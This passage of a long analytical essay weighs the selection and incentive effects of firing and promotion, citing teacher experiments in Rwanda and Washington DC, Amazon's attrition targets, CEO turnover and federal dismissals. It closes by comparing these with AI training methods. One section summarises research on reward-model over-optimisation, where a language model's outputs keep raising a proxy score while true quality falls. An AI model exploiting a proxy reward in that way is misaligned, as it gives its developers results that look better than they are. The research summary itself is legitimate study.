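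Performance pay did not change who left. About 80% of recruits returned for the second year under either contract, and there was no clear sign that the weaker or less motivated ones were more likely to leave. But the experiment varied pay, not dismissal, so it shows who applies when a bonus is offered, and a school that fires its lowest scorers might lose quite different people. Leaver and colleagues also point out that a permanent policy could influence who trains as a teacher, which a two-year trial cannot show.

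### Washington's threat of dismissal

The public schools of Washington DC provide the most detailed evidence about dismissal. Their rating system, IMPACT, combines classroom observations with test results. The district fired the lowest-rated teachers straight away. Those in the next group, rated "minimally effective", faced dismissal if they didn't improve, and highly rated teachers could earn large bonuses.

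*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* compares teachers who scored just above and just below the cutoff under which they were rated "minimally effective" and threatened with dismissal. Teachers a point apart are almost equally good, so a large difference between them the following year probably comes from the threat. About 20% of those just above the cutoff did not return, compared with 31% of those just below. The threatened teachers who stayed did better the next year by 0.27 of a standard deviation of teachers' scores. High performers close to an unusually large reward improved by 0.24.

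The departures are a selection effect, and the 0.27 looks like an incentive effect. However, the two groups of stayers are not quite comparable, because the threat drove away about 11 of every 80 teachers who would otherwise have stayed. In the extreme case where those 11 would have had the lowest scores the next year, their absence alone would raise the average of the rest by about 0.25, assuming scores near the line vary as much as teachers' scores generally. People resign for many reasons, so the true distortion is probably much smaller, but the comparison does not fully separate effort from selection.

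The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), which reviews education research for the American government, judged that the 2013 working paper did not meet its standards because the paper left out information needed to check who had dropped out of the comparison and whether the groups were alike at the start.

*Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) compared teachers who left Washington DC's public schools with their replacements. Replacing a leaver raised pupils' maths results by 0.08 standard deviations on average. When the leaver was a low performer whom the district had pushed out, the gain was 0.21 in maths and 0.14 in reading. Replacing other teachers usually lowered results, though not by a statistically significant amount. Some of the gain from replacing low performers may be regression to the mean, since some of them may have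 scored low through bad luck.

The system removed weak teachers at a much higher rate than strong ones. According to The Hechinger Report, 46% of low performers left (130 people), compared with about 13% of better-rated teachers (roughly 400 people). The 130 include both teachers the district fired and teachers who resigned.

### A rough split for one school system

These figures allow a rough estimate of the two shares. Leaver and colleagues consider the incentive effect in Washington similar to one in a Minnesota study, where pupils' learning rose by 0.03 standard deviations. The selection effect can be estimated by assuming that 20% of low performers would have left without the rule, the same share as among teachers just above the line. If so, the rule caused a further 26% to leave, and each departure raised maths achievement by 0.21 standard deviations.

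Judging by the numbers of leavers, low performers made up about 8% of teachers, and about 16% of all teachers left each year. The last two rows of the table also assume that every teacher in the district responded to the system as strongly as those near the line. The long-run figure uses the earlier formula for the ceiling.

| Where and when | Gain from selection | Gain from incentives | Selection's share |
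|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers' classrooms, first year | 0.055 | 0.016 | 77% |
| All classrooms, first year | 0.005 | 0.03 | 13% |
| All classrooms, long run | 0.03 | 0.03 | About half |

Selection accounts for most of the effect in the classrooms it reaches, but it reaches only about one in fifty each year, while an incentive can affect all of them at once. Selection catches up because its gains accumulate, and in this example it reaches half its maximum effect in about four years. Assuming that everyone responds probably overstates the incentive effect, since most teachers are far from both dismissal and a large bonus. If so, selection's share in the last two rows would be higher.

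*Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, an earlier version of Dee, James and Wyckoff (2021), studied IMPACT after the district revised it and found that an immediate threat of dismissal again led more teachers to resign. It also found that low performers were much more likely than high performers either to leave or to improve. The improvement alone is weak evidence of an incentive effect, because teachers who scored low partly through bad luck would tend to score higher the next time anyway.

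### Projections of mass dismissal

Economists including Eric Hanushek, Douglas Staiger with Jonah Rockoff, and Raj Chetty with John Friedman and Rockoff have projected what would happen if schools routinely dismissed their weakest teachers. Proposals to do this arise because schools can't easily tell before hiring who will teach well, so they have to find out on the job.

The arithmetic is the same as for the sales firm. If a district fires the lowest-scoring 5% of teachers on a score with an accuracy of 0.7, those teachers average 1.44σ below the profession's mean, and replacing them with ordinary recruits recovers that difference. If one σ of teaching skill is worth 0.15 standard deviations of pupils' achievement, each replacement raises achievement in that classroom by 0.22, close to the 0.21 in maths that Adnot and colleagues found. Across the district, the first-year gain is only about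 0.01.

This calculation leaves out incentives, which could make the true gain larger. It also assumes that the rule would not change who applies for the job. The economist Jesse Rothstein objected that a riskier job needs higher pay to attract applicants.

For example, suppose losing her job costs a teacher the equivalent of two years' salary, through time out of work and a fresh start elsewhere. A 5% chance of being fired each year then makes the job less attractive by about 10% of salary, so the district would have to raise pay by that much to attract the same applicants. If it doesn't, the average recruit may get worse. If another 10% of teachers leave each year for unrelated reasons, the rule's long-run gain is about half a σ, and an equal fall in the quality of recruits would cancel it.

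How much extra pay people need depends on how well they can judge their own ability. The 5% risk applies to someone with no idea how well she will teach. With a score of this accuracy, the risk is about 1% for someone who knows she will be average and about 9% for someone who knows she will be one σ below average. If applicants can't judge their own ability, the rule puts off good and weak ones alike. If they can, it puts off weak ones and has little effect on good ones, so selection begins before the school hires anyone.

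In Rwanda, applicants' exam results didn't depend on which contract was advertised, so there is no sign that applicants sorted themselves by academic ability. Nobody there risked losing a job, though. In Washington, the replacements were better than the low performers who left, so the dismissal rule did not use up the supply of adequate teachers. But Washington also offered good teachers much more money, so its success does not show that dismissal would work at ordinary salaries.

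### Forced ranking inside firms

It is harder to separate selection from incentive in the evidence on forced ranking in companies. The simulations of forced ranking hold behaviour constant, so they cannot show how large the selection effect is relative to the incentive effect. The laboratory experiment by Corgnet and colleagues suggests that the incentive effect can be large.

*Forced Ranking Systems and Gender Gaps in Job Tenure*, a paper in *Management Science*, is about how long men and women stay in their jobs at real firms that use forced ranking. Tenure is the right place to look for selection because it shows who stays, but a change in tenure alone doesn't show that the average score rose. If men and women sell equally well and ranking makes one group leave sooner, the firm's membership changes while its sales stay the same. Measuring how much of the effect is selection would also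 require data on the output of the people who left, the people who replaced them, and employees who were there both before and after the rule began.

### How large the share has been

Selection accounted for at most a modest share of the gain in Rwanda, where the best estimate is a fifth, and probably a little under half of the gain in output at Safelite. In Washington, it accounted for perhaps three quarters of the gain in low performers' classrooms, but much less across the district in the first year. These shares can't be applied directly to other organisations because they depend on turnover and time. Safelite lost about a third of its fitters each year and had 19 months to change, while the Rwandan experiment followed a single round of recruits for two years.

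In each case, much of the selection came from people's own choices. Fast fitters had more reason to stay, some Rwandan teachers preferred a chance of a bonus, and many low performers in Washington resigned before anyone could fire them. An organisation that kept its rule secret would lose this self-selection as well as the incentive effect. Its managers would have to find and remove every weak performer themselves, and replacements would apply without knowing how the organisation would judge them.

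### The missing evidence on promotion

None of these studies changed who got promoted, though promotion decides who runs an organisation. Promotion is hard to study partly because choosing talented people and motivating them can conflict. *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2022) models a firm whose employees choose between a safe task and a risky one. The safe task has a known value to the firm and reveals nothing about ability. Talented people succeed more often at the risky task, so success at it is evidence of talent.

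Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, half of them talented, and 100 promotions to give. Each employee chooses between a safe project worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The risky project succeeds 60% of the time for talented employees and 30% for the others, so it is worth 0.45 on average. If everyone chooses the safe project, the firm learns nothing about who is talented, and half the people it promotes are talented. If it promotes only people who have succeeded at a risky project, two thirds of them are talented.

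The rule gives everyone who wants promotion a reason to choose the risky project. If all 1,000 do, the firm loses 50 units of output and gains about 17 additional talented managers. If a talented manager is worth one unit more than an untalented one, the firm is about 33 units worse off. It would do better if only about 220 people chose the risky project, because that would produce enough successes to fill the posts and lose only 11 units. The firm can reduce the number by promoting some people who chose the safe project, which weakens selection, or by paying bonuses to change what people choose.

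An experiment on promotion would have to keep these incentives the same while changing who gets the job. A firm could announce that promotions depend on sales and then settle close cases by lottery. Everyone would have the same reason to sell, but chance would decide whether the slightly better or slightly worse seller managed a team. Benson and colleagues' comparison of marginal promotions comes close to this experiment, with team sales as the outcome. It does not measure whether managers promoted for their sales later choose policies that favour the sales count over the firm's intended goal.

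## How strong must the pressure be?

The pressure needed depends on what works against selection. Turnover unrelated to scores is an obstacle in organisations of any size, and in small groups the main obstacle is chance. Firing the lowest-scoring 1% each year could have a measurable effect in a stable organisation of 10,000 people but no detectable effect in a shop with twelve staff.

### Chance in small groups

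Suppose a firm replaces a fraction *f* of its *N* employees without looking at their scores. The average still moves a little, because the newcomers happen to be better or worse than the people who left. Each replacement changes the firm's total by the difference between two random people, which has a variance of 2σ². With *fN* replacements, the variance of the total change is 2*fN*σ². Dividing by *N*² and taking the square root gives the typical change in the average:

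chance shift in one year = σ√(2*f*/*N*)

By the earlier formula, selection adds *r*σφ(*c*) a year, so it outweighs chance when:

*N* > 2*f* / (*r*²φ(*c*)²)

With an accuracy of 0.7, the group must have more than about 13 people if the firm fires 10% a year, and more than about 57 if it fires 1%. Even at those sizes, the average would fall in roughly one year in seven. Halving the accuracy makes the required group four times as large.

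A team of seven that fires its lowest scorer gains 0.14σ on average, but replacing a random member would typically move the team's average by 0.20σ, up or down. In nearly one year in four, the recruit is worse than the person fired. Someone watching only that team could not tell for years whether the rule was working. McEntire's simulated company had 142 such teams, enough for the luck to mostly cancel out.

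Unrelated departures bring in more random newcomers, which adds to the chance shift. Chance matters less over many years. Because recruits keep coming from the same pool, a workforce that changed only by luck would typically stay within about σ/√*N* of the pool's average, while the gains from selection build up to their ceiling. The table shows how large a group must be for selection to outweigh chance.

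| Share fired each year | In one year, no other departures | In one year, another 10% leave | In the long run, another 10% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57 | 630 | 35 |
| 5% | 19 | 58 | Under 5 |
| 10% | 13 | 27 | Under 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 16 | Under 5 |

Chance is therefore a serious obstacle for a team or small office, and for anyone trying to judge a mild rule after one year, but in a firm of 1,000 it moves the long-run average by only about 0.03σ.

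### When luck accumulates

Population geneticists have a similar rule that selection weaker than roughly one divided by the population size has little effect, because random drift overwhelms it. Drift is the change in a gene's frequency caused by some individuals happening to leave more offspring than others.

The threshold follows from how long drift takes. In a population of *N*, chance alone will usually eliminate a gene variant or spread it to everyone within roughly *N* generations. If the variant gives its carriers an advantage of *s* per generation, selection has about *N* generations to act, and its total effect is around *sN*. When *sN* is well below 1, chance determines the outcome. A 1% advantage would make little difference in a population of 20 but would matter a lot in one of 10,000.

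Luck can accumulate in this way because offspring copy their parents and no outside pool restores the original mix. An ordinary workforce hires from such a pool, but practices that employees copy from one another have no equivalent. If ten people train all the recruits in a firm of 1,000, its sales methods drift roughly as they would in a population of ten. A method would then need to make its users about 10% more likely to be copied for selection to favour it reliably. Geneticists make the same adjustment when they use an "effective" population size, which is usually smaller than the actual population.

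Inheritance therefore improves the best result that selection can reach, but makes selection less dependable. A habit that everyone in a firm shares may have spread because it worked, or because one of the early trainers happened to have it.

### Unrelated turnover

Turnover unrelated to the score multiplies the ceiling on the gain by *f*/(*f* + *u*), where *f* is the share of people fired for their scores and *u* is the share who leave for other reasons. If *u* equals *f*, the ceiling falls by half. If *u* is ten times *f*, it falls by about nine tenths.

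The next table gives the ceiling for an accuracy of 0.7. The last column uses whichever firing rate produces the highest ceiling at that level of turnover.

| Unrelated turnover | Firing 1% | Firing 10% | Best possible firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.31σ | 0.82σ | 0.82σ (firing 12%) |
| 10% | 0.17σ | 0.61σ | 0.66σ (firing 17%) |
| 20% | 0.09σ | 0.41σ | 0.49σ (firing 24%) |
| 30% | 0.06σ | 0.31σ | 0.41σ (firing 28%) |

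When a fifth of the staff leaves each year for reasons other than being fired, no amount of firing can keep the average much more than half a standard deviation above that of new recruits.

Changes in the job have much the same effect as turnover. If a tenth of everyone's advantage fades each year because products and customers change, the ceiling falls about as far as it would if another 10% of staff left.

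Firing more people does not solve the problems of politics or gaming, since harder selection favours whatever the score contains.

### How often organisations fire people

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), private US employers laid off or discharged an average of 1.2% of their staff a month in 2025, or about 14% over the year. Another 2.2% quit each month, or about 26% over the year. The rate of layoffs and discharges in finance and insurance was roughly half the average.

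Most of these dismissals probably had little to do with individual performance. NFFE (2024), a union of federal employees, says that about a third of involuntary departures from private firms are firings for poor performance or misconduct. Such firings would then remove roughly 5% of staff a year. NFFE gives a far lower figure, apparently because it mistook a monthly rate for an annual one.

The federal civil service fires very few people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,489 dismissals in 2013 that involved poor performance, or 0.18% of the permanent workforce. Over the previous decade the rate never exceeded 0.27%. Most of those dismissed were still on probation. Once probation ends, dismissing someone can take six months to a year, and an appeal took another 243 days on average.

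Other sources give rates of 0.25% or 0.5% because they count different things. Sherk (2021) told a congressional committee that agencies had removed 3,939 of 1.6 million tenured employees (0.25%) for performance or misconduct in fiscal 2020, and FedSmith's *Avoiding Action Equals Job Security* (2022) gives almost the same rate for the following year. The Heritage Foundation's *Strengthening the Federal Workforce Through Increased Accountability* counts everyone fired in fiscal 2017 and gives 0.5%. The foundation uses this rate to argue that the government hardly ever fires people, although NFFE, a union, uses the same figure to argue that it does.

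Dismissals understate the pressure if people resign before anyone can fire them. GAO found that more than 2,700 employees left voluntarily in 2012 after a poor rating in the previous three years. Counting all of them as dismissals would raise the rate to only about 0.3%. GAO thinks more poor performers than this left, because many never receive a poor rating. Only about 8,000 of nearly 2 million employees received one in 2013.

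The government then lost many more people in 2025, but this was not mainly selection on performance. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that departures from 22 agencies equalled 17.6% of their workforce. About a third of those who left had accepted paid leave in return for resigning. Terminations, removals and departures to avoid them amounted to at most 2.3% of the workforce, including temporary staff whose appointments had expired. GAO's work on probationary staff notes that agencies could also now consider whether keeping a probationary employee would advance organisational goals. A dismissal may therefore be weaker evidence of poor performance than before.

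The rate at which schools lay off or fire staff falls between those of the civil service and private firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that layoffs and discharges in state and local education averaged 0.3% a month in 2025, or just under 4% a year. This figure includes non-teaching staff and budget layoffs, so the share of teachers fired for poor teaching is probably much lower. Even in Washington, with its unusually strict system, the rule caused only about 2% of teachers to leave each year.

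### Amazon's target

Amazon reportedly aims to move 6% of its office employees out of the company each year. That is less than the 10% of staff that General Electric fired each year in the 1980s, and slightly more than the roughly 5% that private firms seem to fire for poor performance or misconduct. The Seattle Times saw internal documents describing the goal, and Amazon calls these departures "unregretted attrition". If a group fell behind the target, the company encouraged managers to put underperformers into a coaching programme and then move out those who still fell short, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). HRD's *Leaked Amazon memo shows how it forces out employees to hit targets* reports that managers also had to give 5% of staff the lowest rating. Amazon denies that it ranks employees against one another and that a low rating automatically puts someone in the coaching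 programme.

Far more people leave Amazon by choice than are pushed out. Popular Science's *Amazon’s employee retention is not prime, according to leaked data* puts "regretted" attrition at 69% to 81% across staff levels. If these are shares of all departures, as seems likely, a 6% target implies that another 13% to 26% of staff leave each year against the company's wishes. The ceiling would then be 0.26σ to 0.44σ at an accuracy of 0.7.

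In the warehouses, a yearly firing rule could apply to few workers, because most new hires would leave before the company had a year's score for them. Engadget cites a New York Times estimate of about 150% annual turnover among hourly workers, and reports that only one in three people hired in 2021 stayed for 90 days.

Managers can also game the target. Some told Insider that they hired people they intended to fire, to meet the target without losing anyone they valued. Amazon denied hiring people to fire them. FedSmith, commenting on the reports, points out that hiring likely poor performers defeats the purpose of removing them.

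If managers filled half of a 6% firing quota with people they had hired to fire, they would fire only the lowest 3% of the regular staff, and the yearly gain would fall from about 0.08σ to 0.05σ. The poor work of those hires would reduce the gain further. A higher quota gives managers more reason to do this, so the official firing rate can rise while the real pressure barely changes.

### Chief executives

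Chief executives seldom announce that a board fired them, so researchers usually classify departures as forced or voluntary from clues such as age and press reports. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) instead estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well. In their simpler method, they assumed that departures at the best-performing tenth of companies were unrelated to performance, and attributed any higher departure rate at other companies to worse results.

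Each year 11.7% of chief executives left, and Jenter and Lewellen attribute 38% to 55% of these departures to performance. By their estimate, 4.4% to 6.4% of chief executives left because of performance each year, while the usual method classed about 3% as forced out. Even "voluntary" departures were twice as common at the worst-performing companies as at the best.

The pressure is weaker than these rates suggest, because boards do not simply remove the worst performers. In the higher estimate, the chance of a performance-related departure rises from 2.1% a year near the top of the performance ranking to only 13.3% near the bottom. If performance is normally distributed, those who leave for this reason average about half a standard deviation below the mean. If boards instead removed the lowest 6.4%, those removed would average nearly two standard deviations below the mean, so the actual selection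 is only about a quarter as strong.

Boards also respond mainly to the last three or four years of performance. Largely ignoring older results would waste useful evidence if a chief executive's ability were fixed, but Jenter and Lewellen suggest that boards may act as though ability, or fit with the company, changes over time.

The pressure on CEOs seems to vary a good deal from year to year. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) counts 48 forced departures in 2017 (about 1.6%) and 134 in 2024 (about 4.5%) among roughly 3,000 companies. exechange classes departures as forced partly on the basis of poor share-price performance, so its figures are not independent evidence that poor results cause dismissals.

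### Where real organisations stand

The next table shows the ceilings that the formula gives for these rates. The accuracies are assumptions based mostly on the earlier figures for supervisors' ratings. "Other departures" includes layoffs. The ceilings assume that each organisation fires its lowest scorers, except for chief executives, for whom they assume the weaker pattern just described. The last column refers to the three strengths of the claim: the average rises, the organisation behaves as if it wanted only the number, and the organisation searches for new ways to raise the number.

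| Organisation | Fired for performance | Other departures | Assumed accuracy | Ceiling | Strongest plausible claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil service | 0.2% | 13% | 0.5 | 0.02σ | None through firing |
| Average US private employer | At most 5% | 38% | 0.5–0.7 | 0.12–0.17σ | Slightly rising average |
| Washington's schools | 2% | 14% | 0.7 | 0.2σ | Rising average |
| Chief executives of large US companies | 4–6% | 5–7% | 0.5–0.7 | 0.15–0.2σ | Rising average; as-if where boards also appoint on past results |
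| Amazon's office staff | 6% (target) | 13–26% | 0.5–0.7 | 0.2–0.4σ | Rising average; as-if where promotions use the same ratings |
| General Electric in the 1980s | 10% | 10% (assumed) | 0.5–0.7 | 0.4–0.6σ | Rising average; as-if where promotions use the same ratings |

The estimate for Washington agrees with the earlier one, which used pupils' results instead of this formula. At the average private employer, firing can do little because so many people leave for other reasons. Employers vary widely, however, and a firm with the same firing rate but few other departures would have a much higher ceiling.

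No firing rate in the table makes the search claim plausible on its own, because firing supplies no new practices.

A company that cuts its lowest-rated 5% once and refills the posts gains about 0.07σ if its ratings have an accuracy of 0.7. If 15% of its staff leave each year for other reasons, half of that gain is gone in a little over four years. Ranking employees puts little pressure on them unless the company acts on the result. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workers Get Tougher Reviews, Fewer Job Protections* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal personnel policy, has cited Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Uber as users of forced distributions, in which managers must give set shares of staff each rating. Their use of forced distributions does not show how many people any of them fires.

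### Firing at the bottom and promotion at the top

Promotion can have a much larger effect than firing because it fills a few influential posts. In a team of ten with an accuracy of 0.7, the lowest scorer is on average 1.1σ below the mean, so replacing that person raises the team's average by 0.11σ. The highest scorer is on average 1.1σ above the mean and, if made manager, influences the other nine. If each of them moves even a tenth of the way towards the manager's way of working, their behaviour changes by about as much as the firing would change the average.

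Promoting a few people is enough. Just under 3% of the sales workers Benson and colleagues studied became managers in a year, a smaller share than Amazon aims to remove. A single promotion is also a far more reliable sign of the lasting trait than a single firing, since the top scorer of ten is above average in that trait about nine times out of ten. That trait may not be useful in the new job.

Turnover also does less harm among managers than among salespeople. When a salesperson leaves, an ordinary recruit replaces them and the average score slips back. But a firm that promotes from within replaces a departing manager with another high scorer, so each departure gives it another chance to select for high scores.

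Promotion and firing can exert very different amounts of pressure, as they do in the civil service. Between 2009 and 2013, agencies removed twelve people from the Senior Executive Service for poor performance, according to GAO, and most executives who lose that status keep a lower-ranking job. Almost all performance-based selection of senior officials must therefore happen when agencies appoint them or when officials choose to leave.

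Ratings have done little to distinguish candidates for those appointments. Nearly half of federal employees received the top rating in fiscal 2024, Bloomberg Government reports. Choosing at random from the top-rated half yields less than half the gain of choosing from the top tenth. *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate* (Kupor, 2026) announced that the government would lift its ban on forced distributions of ratings in August 2026. The new rule allows limits only on the top two ratings, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*, so it could make promotion more selective without causing any dismissals.

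Chance also matters at the top in another way, because so few people set policy. Suppose a firm promotes ten people purely for their sales, and attitude to legal risk is unrelated to how much people sell. The group's average attitude will typically differ from the staff average by about a third of a standard deviation, and a single chief executive's by about one standard deviation. If the rest of the firm comes to resemble its leaders, these accidental traits will spread along with the ones that earned the promotions. Two firms with the same promotion rule could then sell equally well but treat customers who complain very differently.

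## How does selecting employees compare with training an AI system?

Developers of AI systems also use scores to change behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The network tries something, a program or another model scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts these numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a tutorial quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trains a network to play the video game Pong. If the network makes 200 decisions in each of 100 games and wins 12 of them, the algorithm makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games slightly more likely and the other 17,600 slightly less likely. This wrongly makes many good moves in lost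 games less likely, but good moves are more common in won games, so the errors average out. After about 200,000 games and 800 updates, the network played slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

### What each process does with a score

The table compares this kind of training with the sales firm's rule of firing its 100 lowest scorers each year.

| | Yearly firing | Reinforcement learning |
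|---|---|---|
| What varies | People, who already differ | The outputs of one network, which chooses partly at random |
| What gets a score | A person's whole year | One answer, game or attempt at a task |
| What a low score changes | Who holds the job | Many parameters, each by a small amount |
| How often | Once a year | After each batch, often hundreds or thousands of times |
| How well the result lasts | Only as long as the person stays, apart from what colleagues have learned | Exactly, in any number of copies, though later training can overwrite it |

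Karpathy's 800 updates took three nights on a laptop. At one update a year, the sales firm would need 800 years.

The two processes also differ in how they reward or penalise particular behaviours. If a salesperson makes 2,000 pitches in a year and is fired for finishing in the bottom 100, the firm loses her good pitches along with her bad ones. In training, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of each decision, so the algorithm can discourage a move without discarding the network. But backpropagation does not show which moves won or lost the game. Training a language model with a reward only for its final answer has the same problem, because every step towards the answer gets the same credit. Gradient training is therefore much better than a personnel department at changing a given behaviour, but it may be little better at identifying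 which behaviour to change.

Training can also make fairer comparisons. GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer relative to the others. To compare its staff this way, the sales firm would have to send 30 people to the same customer, and the customer would have to forget each visit before the next.

### The mathematics they share

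Despite these differences, selection and simple reinforcement can follow the same equation. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the share of each type in a population changes. A type spreads if it does better than average, and a larger lead makes it spread faster. In 1997, the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple model of one person's learning follows this equation when each learning step is small.

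Suppose a salesperson uses a pushy pitch a tenth of the time and a gentle one otherwise. The pushy pitch works 40% of the time and the gentle one 20%. After each sale, she moves 1% of the way towards always using the pitch that has just worked. If *x* is the share of pushy pitches, its average change per pitch is:

0.01 × *x* × (success rate of the pushy pitch − her average success rate)

If luck roughly averages out, *x* rises from 10% to about 45% after 1,000 pitches and 86% after 2,000. A firm could follow the same curve if each member used only one pitch and recruits copied their colleagues in proportion to sales. With larger steps, a lucky run can leave her using the worse pitch permanently, much as random drift can spread a poor method through a small firm.

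Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to most of the algorithms that train neural networks. He starts from the Price equation and rewrites change as:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

For a workforce, the force is how steeply success rises with a trait, and the metric is the variance of that trait among the staff. Their product is the covariance in the Price equation, which is the selection effect. The bias term covers changes within individuals, such as salespeople learning on the job.

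Gradient training works on a single set of parameters instead of a population. Frank gets from selection to gradient training by reducing the differences between a population's members until they are almost identical. The force then becomes the gradient, the slope of performance at a single point, and the metric can no longer come from the variance. In the simplest algorithms, the metric is a step size that the programmer chooses.

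Firing works more slowly as the staff become more alike, but training need not slow down for that reason. Gradient training can change any parameter that affects the score, and the programmer sets the pace. It still needs variety in what the network does, because it cannot reinforce a good answer that the network never gives.

Frank says that his law is at first simply a notation for dividing change into parts, and that it is not an empirical hypothesis. It shows that selection and training have the same parts, though the size of each part may differ greatly between the two.

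### Selection in bits

Best-of-*n* sampling resembles hiring more than gradient training does. A language model writes *n* answers to a question. A reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, then scores them and picks the highest. The language model doesn't change, so picking the best answer to one question doesn't improve its answers to the next, just as hiring the best of ten applicants doesn't improve the next ten.

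It is possible to measure this kind of selection in bits. Keeping the top share *p* of a group supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 0.15 for the top 90% and 3.3 for the top tenth. For the best of *n*, the standard formula is:

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of ten gives 1.4 nats, or 2.0 bits. This is less than keeping the top tenth gives, because about a third of groups of ten include nobody from the top tenth of the whole population.

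*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that *K* nats of selection cannot raise the average of a normally distributed quality by more than σ√(2*K*). The table compares this limit with the gains from a perfect score and from one with an accuracy of 0.7.

| Selection | Bits | Limit on the gain | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with accuracy 0.7 |
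|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing the lowest 10% and refilling their posts | 0.10 | 0.38σ | 0.18σ | 0.12σ |
| Keeping the top 90% | 0.15 | 0.46σ | 0.19σ | 0.14σ |
| Picking the best of 10 | 2.0 | 1.7σ | 1.5σ | 1.1σ |
| Keeping the top tenth | 3.3 | 2.1σ | 1.8σ | 1.2σ |
| Picking the best of 8,192 | 11.6 | 4.0σ | 3.8σ | 2.7σ |

The firm loses a third of its 0.15 bits when it refills the posts, because some recruits are as weak as the people they replace. Even without that loss, it would need about thirteen yearly cuts of 10% to gain as many bits as one choice among ten.

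Noise wastes a larger share of the selection than the fall in gains suggests. With an accuracy of 0.7, keeping the top tenth of employees supplies 3.3 bits of information about the score but only about 1.2 bits about the lasting trait, because the rest of the selection favours people who had a good year. Keeping the top 90% supplies 0.15 bits about the score and about 0.02 bits about the trait.

Bits are less useful for comparing firing with gradient training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning to the same reward models, and measured how far each moved a language model from its starting point. Reinforcement learning moved it much further for the same improvement. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. They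 therefore advise against using this distance to compare methods.

### Reward models under pressure

Gao and colleagues mainly studied what happens when developers optimise too hard against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then used the small models to select answers and the large one to check them.

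At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score began to fall, although the small model's kept rising. For best-of-*n*, with *d* as the square root of the selection in nats, the large model's score followed:

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which takes four times as many nats. Because nats grow with the logarithm of *n*, if the peak came when choosing the best of 100 answers, the whole gain would disappear only when choosing the best of about five million. Few organisations choose from so many candidates, but large-scale gaming can spoil a much milder selection, as it did in the example with ten fakers.

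Gao and colleagues think the small reward models went wrong mainly on answers unlike those they had learned from, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall in the large model's score, because that score would then have kept rising. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem.

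Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Performance, as judged by GPT-4 in place of people, followed the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't help and may have made the problem worse.

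Aouad and colleagues worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best result rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the verdicts. For the smallest reward model, however, the data were consistent with both this formula and growth with the logarithm itself. Another AI model again supplied the verdicts, so the result still needs testing with people.

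Training an AI system has been compared to choosing among normally distributed candidates using noisy comparisons, which is close to what a hiring committee does. A firm that has compared only ten pairs of applicants has looked at no more than 20 people. Inviting another 980 to apply will not improve its choice unless it also learns something about them.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy scores whole networks, much as a firing rule scores whole people. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used one to train language models with up to eight billion parameters. In each round they made 30 versions of a model by adding small random changes to all its parameters, and scored each version on the task. They then moved the original model towards the changes that had scored well and away from those that scored badly. The size of the move depends on the covariance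 between score and change, so each round applies the Price equation.

One task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised average accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 18 to 21 for two standard reinforcement learning methods. The smallest model started at 0.1% accuracy. The evolution strategy raised this to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to at most 0.5%, probably because the model gave too few correct answers to reinforce.

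These results count against the idea that firing is weak mainly because it judges whole people. An evolution strategy also scores whole sets of parameters without identifying which ones helped, but it copies exactly and runs for hundreds of rounds. If the sales firm could work this way, it would finish a year's work in a few minutes, and every January it would replace its entire staff with 1,000 slightly different copies of one person, a blend weighted towards last year's best salespeople and away from the worst.

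The evidence is still narrow, because Qiu and colleagues tested their own method on modest-sized models that had already learned a great deal from text. Earlier results favoured gradients. Branwen's essay describes a 2017 comparison in which an evolution strategy needed three to ten times as many trials as standard reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they used 30 versions per round rather than 10,000.

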